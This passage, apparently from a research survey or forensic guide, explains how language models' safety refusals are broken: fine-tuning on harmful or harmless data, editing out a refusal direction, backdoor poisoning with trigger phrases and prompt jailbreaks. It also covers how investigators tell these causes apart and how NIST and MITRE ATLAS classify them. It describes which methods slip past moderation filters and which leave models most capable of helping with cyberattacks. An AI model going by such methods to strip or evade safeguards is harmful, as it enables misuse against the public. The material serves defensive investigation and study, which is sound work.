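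On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B went from 491 safe replies out of 520 to 460 after plain fine-tuning and to 175 after training on the altered examples, so the alteration clearly caused most of the harm. On Sorry-Bench, plain fine-tuning caused most of it. The average score fell by about 40 points after plain fine-tuning and by only ten more with the alteration, and five of the 13 models scored lower after plain fine-tuning than after training on the altered examples. The paper's conclusion that plain fine-tuning cannot account for the effect is therefore well supported on two of the three tests but much weaker on Sorry-Bench.

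Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, was an exception to the general fall. Its Sorry-Bench score was only 22.5 to begin with. Plain fine-tuning raised it to 31.1, and training on the altered examples raised it to 40.2.

The hosted models also lost much of their safety. The provider of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted the whole dataset, and the model's scores then fell from 99.62 to 54.04 on AdvBench, from 76.82 to 41.36 on Sorry-Bench and from 96.97 to 52.12 on HEx-PHI.

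Automated judges make mistakes, but probably too few to explain differences this large. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) compared a similar judge with two people on 288 replies. The judge agreed with each person about 82% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 76%.

Guo and colleagues ran several further checks:

- **Random text.** They repeated the training with random text in place of the chosen alteration. This did much less damage, especially to Gemma-2-2B, so the effect does not come from putting just any odd text into the answers.
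- **Another dataset.** Altered examples from Dolly-15K, a different harmless collection, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's AdvBench score to 42.50.
- **Prompting.** They put up to ten altered examples into the prompt instead of training on them, and the models' safety did not fall. The attack therefore seems to need a change to θ and cannot be carried out through x alone.
- **Other abilities.** GPT-oss became much worse at writing database queries, while the Gemma-2 models kept most of their skill. Losses were larger in mathematical reasoning and smaller in summarising conversations, where some models even improved.

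They also offer a proof of why training on harmless requests can affect harmful ones. It assumes that the model's internal signals are a weighted mixture,

h = ρh_r + (1 − ρ)h_n

where h_r comes from the refusal habit, h_n comes from the request itself, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the refusal habit. Let Δh be the change that one step of training makes to these signals. The proof then gives

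‖Δh_harmful − Δh_harmless‖ ≤ K(1 − ρ)

where K is a constant that depends on the model, the training and how different the two requests are. The more the refusal habit dominates the signals, the closer a change learned on a harmless request must be to the change it causes on a harmful one. At ρ = 1 the two are identical. This is a reasonable explanation of why the effect carries over, but it only limits how different the two changes can be. It doesn't predict how many harmful requests the model will answer, and real models need not fit the assumed mixture exactly.

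### Ordinary data

The plain fine-tuning in this experiment in effect tested how training can weaken refusals by accident. Nobody had altered the examples, yet the average Sorry-Bench score fell by half. On AdvBench, Llama-2-13B fell from 99.23 to 56.92 and Gemma-1.1-7B from 100 to 54.42, while Gemma-2-2B lost less than four points. If the travel company had picked one of the first two models, its house-style training could have done about as much damage as an attack.

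Researchers disagree about how often harmless fine-tuning makes a model give more harmful answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a sharp rise as the usual result, and cites earlier work in which the rise levelled off after as few as 100 examples. But Wang and colleagues found that ordinary data barely affected any of their three models. Kazdan and colleagues saw GPT-4o answer fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning (4%, down from 9%), and suspected that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly.

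Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model and test, but results can differ even when both are the same. Wang's and Guo's groups both trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of Alpaca and tested it on Sorry-Bench. One group's model averaged 1.36 on the five-point scale, close to consistent refusal, while the other group's judge rated 65% of replies unsafe. The groups used different judges and trained the model differently, so both results could be right. But nobody can tell the travel company how much safety it should have expected to lose, and a large loss is not evidence that somebody intended it.

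*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports that models that process sound, like text models, can lose their safety alignment after training on harmless audio, "with no adversary involved".

### No training data

Emil edited the weights directly, so there is no training file to examine. Finding a refusal direction does require a set of harmful and harmless requests, which an investigator could mistake for training data, but the person making the edit only runs them through the model to measure its internal activations.

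An attack without training can be more dangerous than one with it. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) applied refusal-direction removal, which involves no training, and FAR.AI's mixed-data training to six open-weight models. Each method reduced refusals more than the other on three of the models. Mixed-data training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98.4% to 24.9%, while refusal-direction removal lowered it to 9.9%. On a Qwen model that reasons before it answers, refusal-direction removal lowered the rate only from 81.2% to 70.6%, while training lowered it to 34.8%.

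The methods differed more in how much they reduced the models' abilities. On ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the models lost an average of 13.4% of their performance after mixed-data training, but only 2.2% after the edit. The edited models also made up less when summarising conversations, and all six were better at assisting with cyberattacks than their trained counterparts, though some only slightly. Emil's published model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than Carlos's, even if it refuses more often.

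### Who supplied the data, and why

Once investigators know what the data contained, they need to find out who supplied it and what that person wanted. If the person who had the model trained also chose the data to break its refusals, the case is a fine-tuning attack, as with Carlos and Dina. If an outsider planted the data without the knowledge of the person training the model, it is data poisoning, as with Farah and the software company. If nobody was trying to weaken the refusals, their loss was an accident.

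Research papers often use "poisoning" more broadly. Murphy and colleagues use it for mixing harmful examples into their own uploads, and Kazdan and colleagues call their harmless training set a "data-poisoning attack". In both studies, the customers who wanted the altered model supplied the data themselves. This usage makes sense from the point of view of the provider, which runs the training without knowing what the data is for. But it puts Dina in the same category as Farah, and an investigator who reads "poisoning" in a report may look for an outsider who doesn't exist.

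Poisoning does not require control over much of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The researchers varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total. If Farah planted 200 conversations, they would make up 10% of a collection of 2,000 but only 0.1% of a collection of 200,000, and this evidence suggests they could be about as effective in either. The software company therefore cannot assume that planted conversations will have little effect because they come from a very large forum.

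Planted examples don't have to be harmful either. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) presents a way to plant a trigger using only harmless questions and answers, to avoid detection by safety filters. Farah therefore wouldn't be cleared if the forum data contained nothing harmful. Any harmful examples in it also wouldn't prove that the software company wanted them there.

The hardest cases to classify are those in which an honest customer and an attacker would upload the same file. Many companies want a model that doesn't refuse safe questions. Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this, using safe requests that it had wrongly refused. Needless refusals on 250 safe prompts fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 11% to 87%. A similar training set raised that share to 59% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4.1. A company training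 a model this way in good faith would have caused the increase by accident, but an attacker could do the same thing deliberately.

The training data sometimes reveals the customer's aim. Yoon and colleagues ran five training sets through OpenAI's moderation filter. The sets contained nothing harmful, but each could weaken refusals, and the filter flagged none of them. When the researchers asked five recent language models to check the same data for malicious intent, the models usually found signs of it in three of the sets, because the examples contained artificial patterns that an ordinary customer would have no reason to include. The models almost never flagged the set that resembled a normal request for fewer needless refusals. Checking the data for intent therefore works on clumsy attacks, but for the rest an investigator needs other evidence, such as what the customer asked the finished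 model or whether anyone tested its refusals before putting it to use.

Researchers complicate classification further because they carry out the same attacks in order to report them. The record for Kazdan's group would match Dina's on what changed and what the data contained, and would differ only in the aim. The aim should therefore have its own entry, so that it can be corrected without changing the rest of the record.

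"Accident" can also be too generous a label. A company that knows about these findings and trains away needless refusals without checking what else the model will now answer has knowingly taken a risk, even though it has not attacked anyone. The travel company did not know about the risk.

### Is it a jailbreak?

Guo and colleagues write that "our method is not a jailbreak attack" because they introduced no harmful content during training. Their survey of earlier work lists fine-tuning on adversarial examples among the jailbreak methods, so their criterion must be harmful content, not whether the method changes the weights. By this standard, Carlos jailbroke his model but Dina did not, even though both used the same service for the same purpose.

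There is a good practical reason to distinguish attacks that use harmful training data from those that use harmless data. A provider that screens training data for harmful content has a chance of catching Carlos, whose data is harmful, but almost none of catching Dina, whose data is harmless. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful set from Kazdan's group but trained on the harmless one, and Llama Guard flagged everything in one of Wang's sets and nothing in another. If the provider calls both attacks "jailbreaks", it may believe that its filter covers both. A separate name for harmless-data attacks helps prevent that mistake.

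But this justifies recording what the data contained, not using it to decide what counts as a jailbreak. In both cases somebody sets out to defeat a model's refusals, and the model then answers harmful requests. Guo and colleagues call the resemblance to a jailbreak inadvertent, but they also say that they use unlearning "as a tool for adversarial purposes". The training data is harmless, but the attack still involves harmful content, because a user has to make a harmful request to get a harmful answer from the altered model.

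The line between harmful and harmless training data is also unclear, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Moderation filters flagged 10% of one ordinary dataset and none of a set that contained encoded harmful material. If attacks were classified by what the filters flagged, training on the encoded set would not count as a jailbreak, while training on the ordinary dataset might partly count as one.

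Other researchers who use only harmless data don't follow this rule and use "jailbreak" to name the outcome. Kazdan and colleagues say they "jailbreak" several models, and Yoon and colleagues use the word in their title.

The paper is right in one sense. Its method is not a prompt jailbreak, because it changes θ and leaves x alone. That would be equally true if every training example had been harmful. Whether to call the result a jailbreak in a wider sense is a choice about vocabulary, but anyone who uses the word for any deliberate defeat of a model's refusals should apply it to both Carlos and Dina.

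### Is it unlearning?

The authors' preferred term is "refusal unlearning", which is only partly accurate. Their own summary of machine unlearning includes the usual condition that the model keep the rest, which in the notation used for replies means

P(y | x; θ′) ≈ P(y | x; θ)

for every request x outside the target. Guo and colleagues explicitly drop this condition, because they define no set of data to retain and are not trying to preserve the models' general usefulness. The damage to GPT-oss's database queries would count as a failure in ordinary unlearning, but their definition allows it. They only require that the altered model prefer a harmful answer to a refusal for at least some harmful requests. Almost any training that damages refusals would meet this standard, including the travel company's.

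It's also not obvious what the models forgot. After the training, they still begin their replies as if they were going to refuse, and then answer anyway. Kazdan and colleagues, whose attack has a similar result, provide a useful way to describe this. Let R mean that a reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal, and A that it gives the harmful answer. Then

P(A) = P(A | R) P(R) + P(A | not R) P(not R)

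An attack can lower P(R), the chance that a response opens with a refusal, or it can leave that opening in place and raise P(A | R), the chance that a harmful answer follows it. In one test on Llama-3-8B, P(R) fell only from 91% to 86%, while P(A | R) rose from 4% to 65%.

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, plain fine-tuning worked mainly by making refusals rarer, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Models fine-tuned on the altered examples nearly always opened their replies with a refusal, but the replies were unsafe more often. These models therefore still produced the words of a refusal but no longer stopped after them. "Unlearning" is a fair name for that loss, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the rest of the model is intact. A record should describe the method as fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen to break refusals.

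The difference affects measurement too. Lermen's group counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which was good enough for a model that had stopped using them. The models that Guo's group altered would look almost perfectly safe by the same count.

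## Telling the causes apart when the answers look the same

An investigator often starts with a single harmful answer and no training file. That isn't enough to identify the cause, because prompts, edits and further training can all exploit the same weaknesses in a model's safety training.

### Why different attacks end in similar answers

Safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, which had gone through pre-training only. They took a set of harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the two versions' predictions differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

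D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero where the two models agree exactly. D was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer has begun, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

Starting a reply with a refusal is also enough to make a model without safety training look fairly safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began its replies with a few words of refusal, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

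Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to how developers train models. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In preference training, developers score the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for them to score low.

Very different attacks can exploit shallow safety training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Prefilling supplies a different opening for the reply, and many automated searches look for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely. Repeated random sampling sometimes produces one by chance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the predictions for the first tokens most. After six updates on 100 such examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. When Qi and colleagues trained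 a model to recover from harmful openings, it resisted prompt searches, prefilling and random sampling better. This is good evidence that shallow training contributes to the success of all three, though the researchers don't claim it explains every attack. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a paper on a defence, also describes strong protection at the start of a reply and little after it.

The models that Guo and colleagues altered with harmless examples fit the pattern less well. They begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, whereas in Qi's experiment, beginning with a refusal made even a base model mostly safe.

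A change to the input, x, can also have much the same effect on a model's activations as a change to the weights, θ. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight models from five families. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In a preliminary analysis, ending prompts with strings of characters found by automated search suppressed the same direction.

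### Later findings on the refusal direction

Later work supports the practical result but not the idea that refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal and found several that work independently of one another. They also found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

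r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are a few basic directions and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone controls refusal, so the one that Arditi's group found may be one of many that would have worked.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crime, to answer an incomplete question or to do something the model cannot do. They computed 11 directions and found that pairs typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and mainly the style of the refusals differed. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests.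 An edited copy may therefore still refuse some requests, so an investigator can't infer from those refusals that nobody has edited it.

Prompt jailbreaks vary more. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained small detectors to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in the training, accuracy was at least 70% for all five models and above 80% for three. On a method left out of the training, it often fell below chance. Detectors that could pick up non-linear patterns, which no single direction can capture, also gave the researchers more reliable control over the model's behaviour. These results are evidence against a single internal signature for prompt jailbreaks. A detector might recognise a familiar attack but miss a new one, so a negative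 result is weak evidence that no attack took place.

Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and that the harmfulness signal can survive a jailbreak that suppresses refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Two models could therefore give the same harmful answer even though only one still represents the request as harmful.

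### How much one harmful answer proves

A manipulative prompt and an altered model can both make the same answer y likely, so P(y | x′, s; θ) and P(y | x, s; θ′) can both be high. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, by Guo and colleagues, reports results of both kinds for Gemma-2-2B. Prompts from an automated search got unsafe answers from the original model on 48.85% of AdvBench's harmful requests, and the altered model gave unsafe answers to 66.15% of the same requests when asked plainly. If an investigator had thought a manipulative prompt and an altered model equally likely, one unsafe answer would raise the probability of an altered model only from 50% to 58%.

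Suppose the investigator knows that the request was plain, and that the model was either the original Llama-3.1-8B or a copy altered by Guo's method. On AdvBench, the original gave unsafe answers 5.58% of the time and the altered copy 66.35%. Suppose also that one copy in ten is altered. Let A mean that this copy is altered, O that it is the original, and u that the answer is unsafe. Bayes' rule gives

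P(A | u) = P(u | A) P(A) / [ P(u | A) P(A) + P(u | O) P(O) ]

= (0.6635 × 0.10) / (0.6635 × 0.10 + 0.0558 × 0.90) ≈ 0.57

One unsafe answer therefore raises the probability that the model is an altered copy from 10% to about 57%. There is still about a 43% chance that the model is unaltered and failed to refuse.

Odds make it easier to account for a second answer. An unsafe answer is 0.6635 / 0.0558, or about 11.9, times as likely from the altered copy, so each independent unsafe answer multiplies the odds that the copy is altered by 11.9. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 1.3 to 1 after one unsafe answer and about 15.7 to 1 after two, a probability of about 94%. If the first answer had been safe, the probability would have dropped from 10% to about 4%. If only one copy in a hundred were altered, rather than one in ten, one unsafe answer would raise the probability to just 11%.

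Real requests are not independent. The original model failed 29 of 520 requests, which is where the 5.58% average comes from. If it fails the same 29 every time, repeating one of them will produce a second unsafe answer whether or not anybody altered the model, so the probability should stay at 57%. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree with requests that share a subject or use similar words.

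How a case comes to light also matters, because users tend to report the answers that shocked them and not the refusals before them. If a user tried 20 plain requests and reported that at least one got an unsafe answer, the report would raise the probability of an altered copy only from 10% to about 14%. Even if the requests were independent, the original model would give at least one unsafe answer in 20 requests about 68% of the time.

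The rates also hold only for this model, this method and this test:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers, original | Unsafe answers, changed copy | Probability of a changed copy after one unsafe answer, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's method, AdvBench | 5.58% | 66.35% | 57% |
| Guo's method, HEx-PHI | 7.88% | 60.61% | 46% |
| Guo's method, Sorry-Bench | 21.14% | 86.36% | 31% |
| Plain fine-tuning, AdvBench | 5.58% | 11.54% | 19% |

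The original model gives unsafe answers so often on Sorry-Bench that an unsafe answer there is weaker evidence of alteration. Gemma-2-2B gave no unsafe answers on AdvBench before it was altered, so the formula would treat a single one as certain proof, but 520 requests are too few to justify that certainty.

### The checks, in order

The investigator should first read everything the model processed, including the system instructions, earlier turns, documents, saved notes and any text that somebody wrote at the start of the reply. If all of it is plain and the instructions are the usual ones, neither x nor s caused the answer. This conclusion requires a complete log, because some of this text may never have appeared on the user's screen. Finding a manipulative prompt doesn't rule out altered weights, because an attacker may have trained the model to comply with that prompt, as Murphy and colleagues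 did.

Next, the investigator should repeat the request plainly in a new conversation, with the same instructions and settings, and try other plain harmful requests. Somebody has to judge each reply as a whole, because a reply may open with a refusal and then answer in full. Consistently safe replies rule out most broad alterations. At the AdvBench rates, Guo's altered Llama would give five safe replies in a row only about 0.4% of the time if the requests were independent. A single unsafe reply in five is much weaker evidence, since the original model would give at least one about 25% of the time.

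A compromised model can still give safe replies. If it was trained to comply when a prompt contains a trigger, it may refuse every harmful request that lacks the trigger. Strict system instructions can also hide an edit. Arditi and colleagues tested edited Llama-2 models on 159 harmful requests, with and without the default instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 4.4% of the time with the instructions and 62.9% without them. An investigator who controls the instructions should test both ways.

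#### Comparing with a reference copy

A reference copy is the model as its developer released it, running under known conditions. If it gives the same kinds of reply as the suspect system to the same full input, a change to the weights becomes less likely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical comparison that needs only the text of the replies. Let S be the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The test estimates

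M = S(reference, reference) + S(suspect, suspect) − 2 S(reference, suspect)

M is zero when the two systems produce replies with the same probabilities, and a large M means the probabilities differ. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven produced replies with different probabilities from those of the weights Meta had released. In a separate experiment, the test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data. It worked even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

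A difference between the two systems is not evidence of an attack, because providers may store the weights at lower precision to save money or add a hidden statistical mark to the text, and either can trigger the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a busy provider may send requests to a different version of a model, and that lower precision or fine-tuning may weaken safety unintentionally. The investigator should therefore compare the systems' replies to harmful requests as well as their general output.

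A match can mislead too, because a provider may send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this that allows for the undocumented settings honest providers use. With 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. Two earlier tests, including Gao's, detected none of the 10% substitution when adjusted to tolerate the same provider settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test queries and send those to the genuine model.

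If a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no reference copy. They can compare the service's current replies with earlier ones, but only if somebody saved enough of them.

#### Verifying the fingerprint

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an organisation for open-source software security, lists the hash of every file in a model's package and puts one digital signature over the whole list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as a basis for verifying a model's origin and authenticity.

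If the hashes match the developer's, nobody has changed those files since the developer signed them. This rules out a saved edit like Emil's, provided that the server loaded those files. It does not rule out an add-on weight file, a program that alters the activations, or training data that somebody poisoned before the signing. A valid signature also proves only who signed, and Emil could produce one for his edited model by signing it himself.

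A hash mismatch can also be innocent, since converting the weights to another format or a lower precision changes every hash. If the hashes match but the suspect system answers requests that the reference copy refuses under the same input and settings, the investigator should look for an add-on file or an altered program.

#### Reading the training records and testing the filter

Fine-tuning records can show who trained the model, when, and on what. If a provider's records are complete and show no job for the version in question, the refusals were not removed through its fine-tuning service. Missing records prove nothing about an open-weight model, because people can train one at home without keeping any. Harmless training examples don't prove a customer innocent either, as Dina's case shows.

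The last check is on the filter, g, which must also have let the answer through. The investigator should take the version of the filter that was running on the day of the incident and give it the saved request and reply, without running the model. If the filter blocks them, it was probably off, bypassed or less strict at the time. If it lets them through, it failed to detect the harm, but this doesn't show why the model wrote the answer.

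None of the six cases involves a change to the filter. The other checks should give roughly these results:

| Case | Plain harmful requests | Comparison with a reference copy | Fingerprint | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refused | Matches | Matches | Nothing relevant |
| Carlos | Answered | Differs | Differs, or there is an add-on file | Harmful examples |
| Dina | Often answered | Differs | Differs, or there is an add-on file | Harmless examples |
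| Emil | Answered | Differs | Differs from the developer's | None |
| The travel company | Answered more often than before | Differs | Differs, or there is an add-on file | Ordinary correspondence |
| Farah | Answered more often than before | Differs from the version before training | Matches the software company's own signed file | Forum data that includes the planted conversations |

Only the training records distinguish Carlos's case from Dina's and the travel company's. Farah's case would pass a fingerprint check against the company's own release, because the company did the training itself.

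### What altered models keep and lose

When there are no records, side effects can offer clues about how somebody altered a model. Halloran's mixed-data training used 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. Of the six models in that comparison, three reason before they answer. Mixed-data training and refusal-direction removal left Llama-3.1-8B in very different condition:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | After mixed-data training | After refusal-direction removal |
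|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 79.9% | 30.9% | 80.3% |
| General knowledge | 68.3% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| Summaries that contradict or go beyond the source | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Success in writing prompts that jailbreak another model, Qwen3-4B | 59.7% | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| Help with requests for cyberattacks | 98.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The clearest difference is in the share of faulty summaries, which rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points across the six models after training and fell by 1.7 points after the edit. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, errors rose by 8.9 points after training and 3.6 after the edit.

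Halloran also had each altered model try to jailbreak two intact ones, with up to 20 attempts at each of 200 harmful goals. The edited models succeeded 27.7% more often than the trained ones on average, and 40.2% more often among the reasoning models. In six of the 12 comparisons, training made a model worse at jailbreaking than it was originally. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, succeeded against ordinary Llama-3.1-8B 64.6% of the time before any change, 35.2% after training and 70.4% after the edit.

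The original Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all the harmful requests in a different test, but it already helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, so removing its refusals could hardly raise the cyberattack score. The harmless part of the training data consisted of book passages to complete, so other training data might do less damage to a model's abilities.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found a similar split in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared refusal-direction removal with training on harmful examples and with training that rewarded the model for its own harmful answers. All three methods brought the models close to the maximum score for harmfulness. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4% after training on harmful examples, but stayed near 77% after the other two methods.

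Reward training had a different side effect. The reward-trained Llama answered questions about things that don't exist as if they were real 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the original and 12.5% for the edited version. The version trained on harmful examples did so 98.3% of the time. At least among these three methods, a copy that is good at mathematics but invents facts about imaginary things is therefore more likely to have had reward training than an edit.

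The altered models also differed in how well they still recognised harm. When Kabir and Tiganj asked them whether requests broke safety policy, the reward-trained models judged about as well as the originals, while those trained on harmful examples did much worse. An investigator therefore can't rule out an attack by asking a model to identify harmful requests, because it may identify them and still answer them.

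The researchers also told the models to reflect on safety before answering. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the reward-trained Qwen dropped from 5.0 to 1.0, while the Qwen trained on harmful examples dropped only from 4.8 to 4.1. The corresponding Llama scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 and from 4.9 to 2.5 respectively, so they don't support the researchers' view that this is a general difference between the methods. The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the training runs, and that training on harmful examples may have done more damage partly because it took more training to reach the same harmfulness.

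Later training can make the causes harder to tell apart. After Halloran trained the edited models further on 243,000 ordinary instructions, all six refused more often. Their success at jailbreaking other models fell by an average of 37.5% according to the paper's introduction, or 45.3% according to its results section. Help with cyberattacks fell in half the models and rose in the other half. Someone who downloads an edited model and trains it for ordinary work may therefore end up with one that refuses many plain requests but can still help with an attack.

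## Placing the case in the published schemes

Once an investigator knows what caused a harmful answer, people such as the provider's security team, a government office that collects reports, or whoever compiles the yearly statistics will need a name for the cause. Four published schemes provide names. They come from NIST, the US standards institute; MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation; Microsoft; and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Each scheme sorts attacks by a different principle, so an incident that MITRE calls a jailbreak may belong in a different category under NIST's scheme.

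### NIST: the attacker's goal and access

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) first classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a system for other users, make it do its job wrongly, get private information out of it, or use it for something its owner has tried to prevent. NIST calls the last goal misuse enablement and defines it as "circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner on its use". Safety training and system instructions both count as technical restrictions.

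The attacker's access then determines the type of attack. Vassilev and colleagues use "jailbreak" only for direct prompting attacks that try to get past limits on a model's output. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and only needs to send it queries, as Ana did. Fine-tuning circumvention is "fine-tuning to remove model refusal behaviour or other model-level safety interventions". It requires model control, which Carlos and Dina had as customers of a fine-tuning service. Their attacks both count as fine-tuning circumvention, since the definition does not depend on what the training examples contained.

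Emil's case is harder to place because he removed a model's refusals without fine-tuning. His goal and access both match fine-tuning circumvention, which Vassilev and colleagues describe more loosely elsewhere in the taxonomy, as attacks that remove refusal behaviour. The most accurate label is probably "misuse enablement through model control", with fine-tuning circumvention as the closest named type.

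The word "owner" causes another difficulty. If Emil owns the system on his computer, he has circumvented only his own restrictions, and his case would fall outside misuse enablement. NIST probably didn't mean this, since it gives openly accessible weights as an example of the access needed to circumvent restrictions by fine-tuning.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, as Farah does. In model poisoning, the attacker uses control of the model, for example to offer other developers a pre-trained model with a hidden fault. If Farah's conversations taught the assistant to stop refusing whenever a certain phrase appeared, NIST would call this backdoor poisoning, and the phrase would act as a "universal jailbreak". Planting the conversations and typing the phrase are separate acts, possibly by different people, so each needs its own label. The jailbreak-tuning that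 Murphy's group studied also needs two labels, because it is fine-tuning circumvention followed by a jailbreak.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also has an index that gives attacks code numbers, but it covers less than the text does. The only attack it lists under misuse is prompt injection, and the text uses the same code for direct prompting attacks. Fine-tuning circumvention has no code. Data poisoning has codes only under availability and integrity, although a diagram in the taxonomy shows control of training data as a route to misuse. Someone who files incidents by code could therefore file Ana's case correctly, but would have to put Farah's under a goal other than misuse and would find no code for Carlos's, Dina's or Emil's. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy has carried a notice of an error in the index, but that error is on the page before the misuse codes.

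The travel company has no place in the taxonomy, because NIST leaves out failures that happen without an adversary.

### MITRE ATLAS: the technique and its result

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue for describing attacks on AI systems step by step. It lists tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). One incident can have several labels, because most attacks have several steps. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that a project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The wording below comes from the July 2026 release unless an older version is named.

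MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines a jailbreak by its result. An attacker gets a model to ignore or override its safeguards and produce "outputs the model is intended to withhold", whether "via adversarial prompting, or by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". MITRE's examples include fine-tuning, targeted editing, add-on weight files and the removal of guardrails. By this definition, Ana, Carlos, Dina and Emil all jailbroke a model.

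The entry leaves a small doubt about whether it covers Carlos and Dina. It describes changes to the weights as possible with open-source models or when the attacker gains full access, and customers of a fine-tuning service have neither. But the general definition covers what they did, and nothing suggests that MITRE meant to exclude fine-tuning services.

#### How the definition changed

MITRE used to define a jailbreak much more narrowly. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a copy of older ATLAS data in which a jailbreak is a carefully crafted prompt injection that makes the model respond freely to any input. The copy includes entries MITRE created on 12 March 2025, so MITRE was still using the narrow definition then. Only Ana's case was a jailbreak by that definition.

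insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, a copy on another website, preserves an intermediate version. In this version, the attacker may target "the inputs or the architecture" of a model, and the examples include retraining and suppressing the refusal signal. The present wording cites a paper from January 2026, and another copy, PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jailbreak*, had that wording by May. MITRE therefore probably adopted it between January and May.

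The current wording no longer explicitly mentions suppressing internal signals. But someone who runs a model with a program that alters its activations has still modified a safety mechanism in the ordinary sense, so "LLM Jailbreak" remains a reasonable label.

#### The entries for manipulating a model and its data

"Manipulate AI Model" is a separate entry for what the attacker did to the model, whatever the purpose. MITRE's earlier version of the entry covered changes to the weights, changes to the architecture, and malware hidden in the file. In the July release, one of its sub-entries, "Poison AI Model", includes direct edits to the weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. Carlos, Dina and Emil therefore need this label as well as "LLM Jailbreak", although "poison" is an odd word for what they did, since each of them wanted the altered model.

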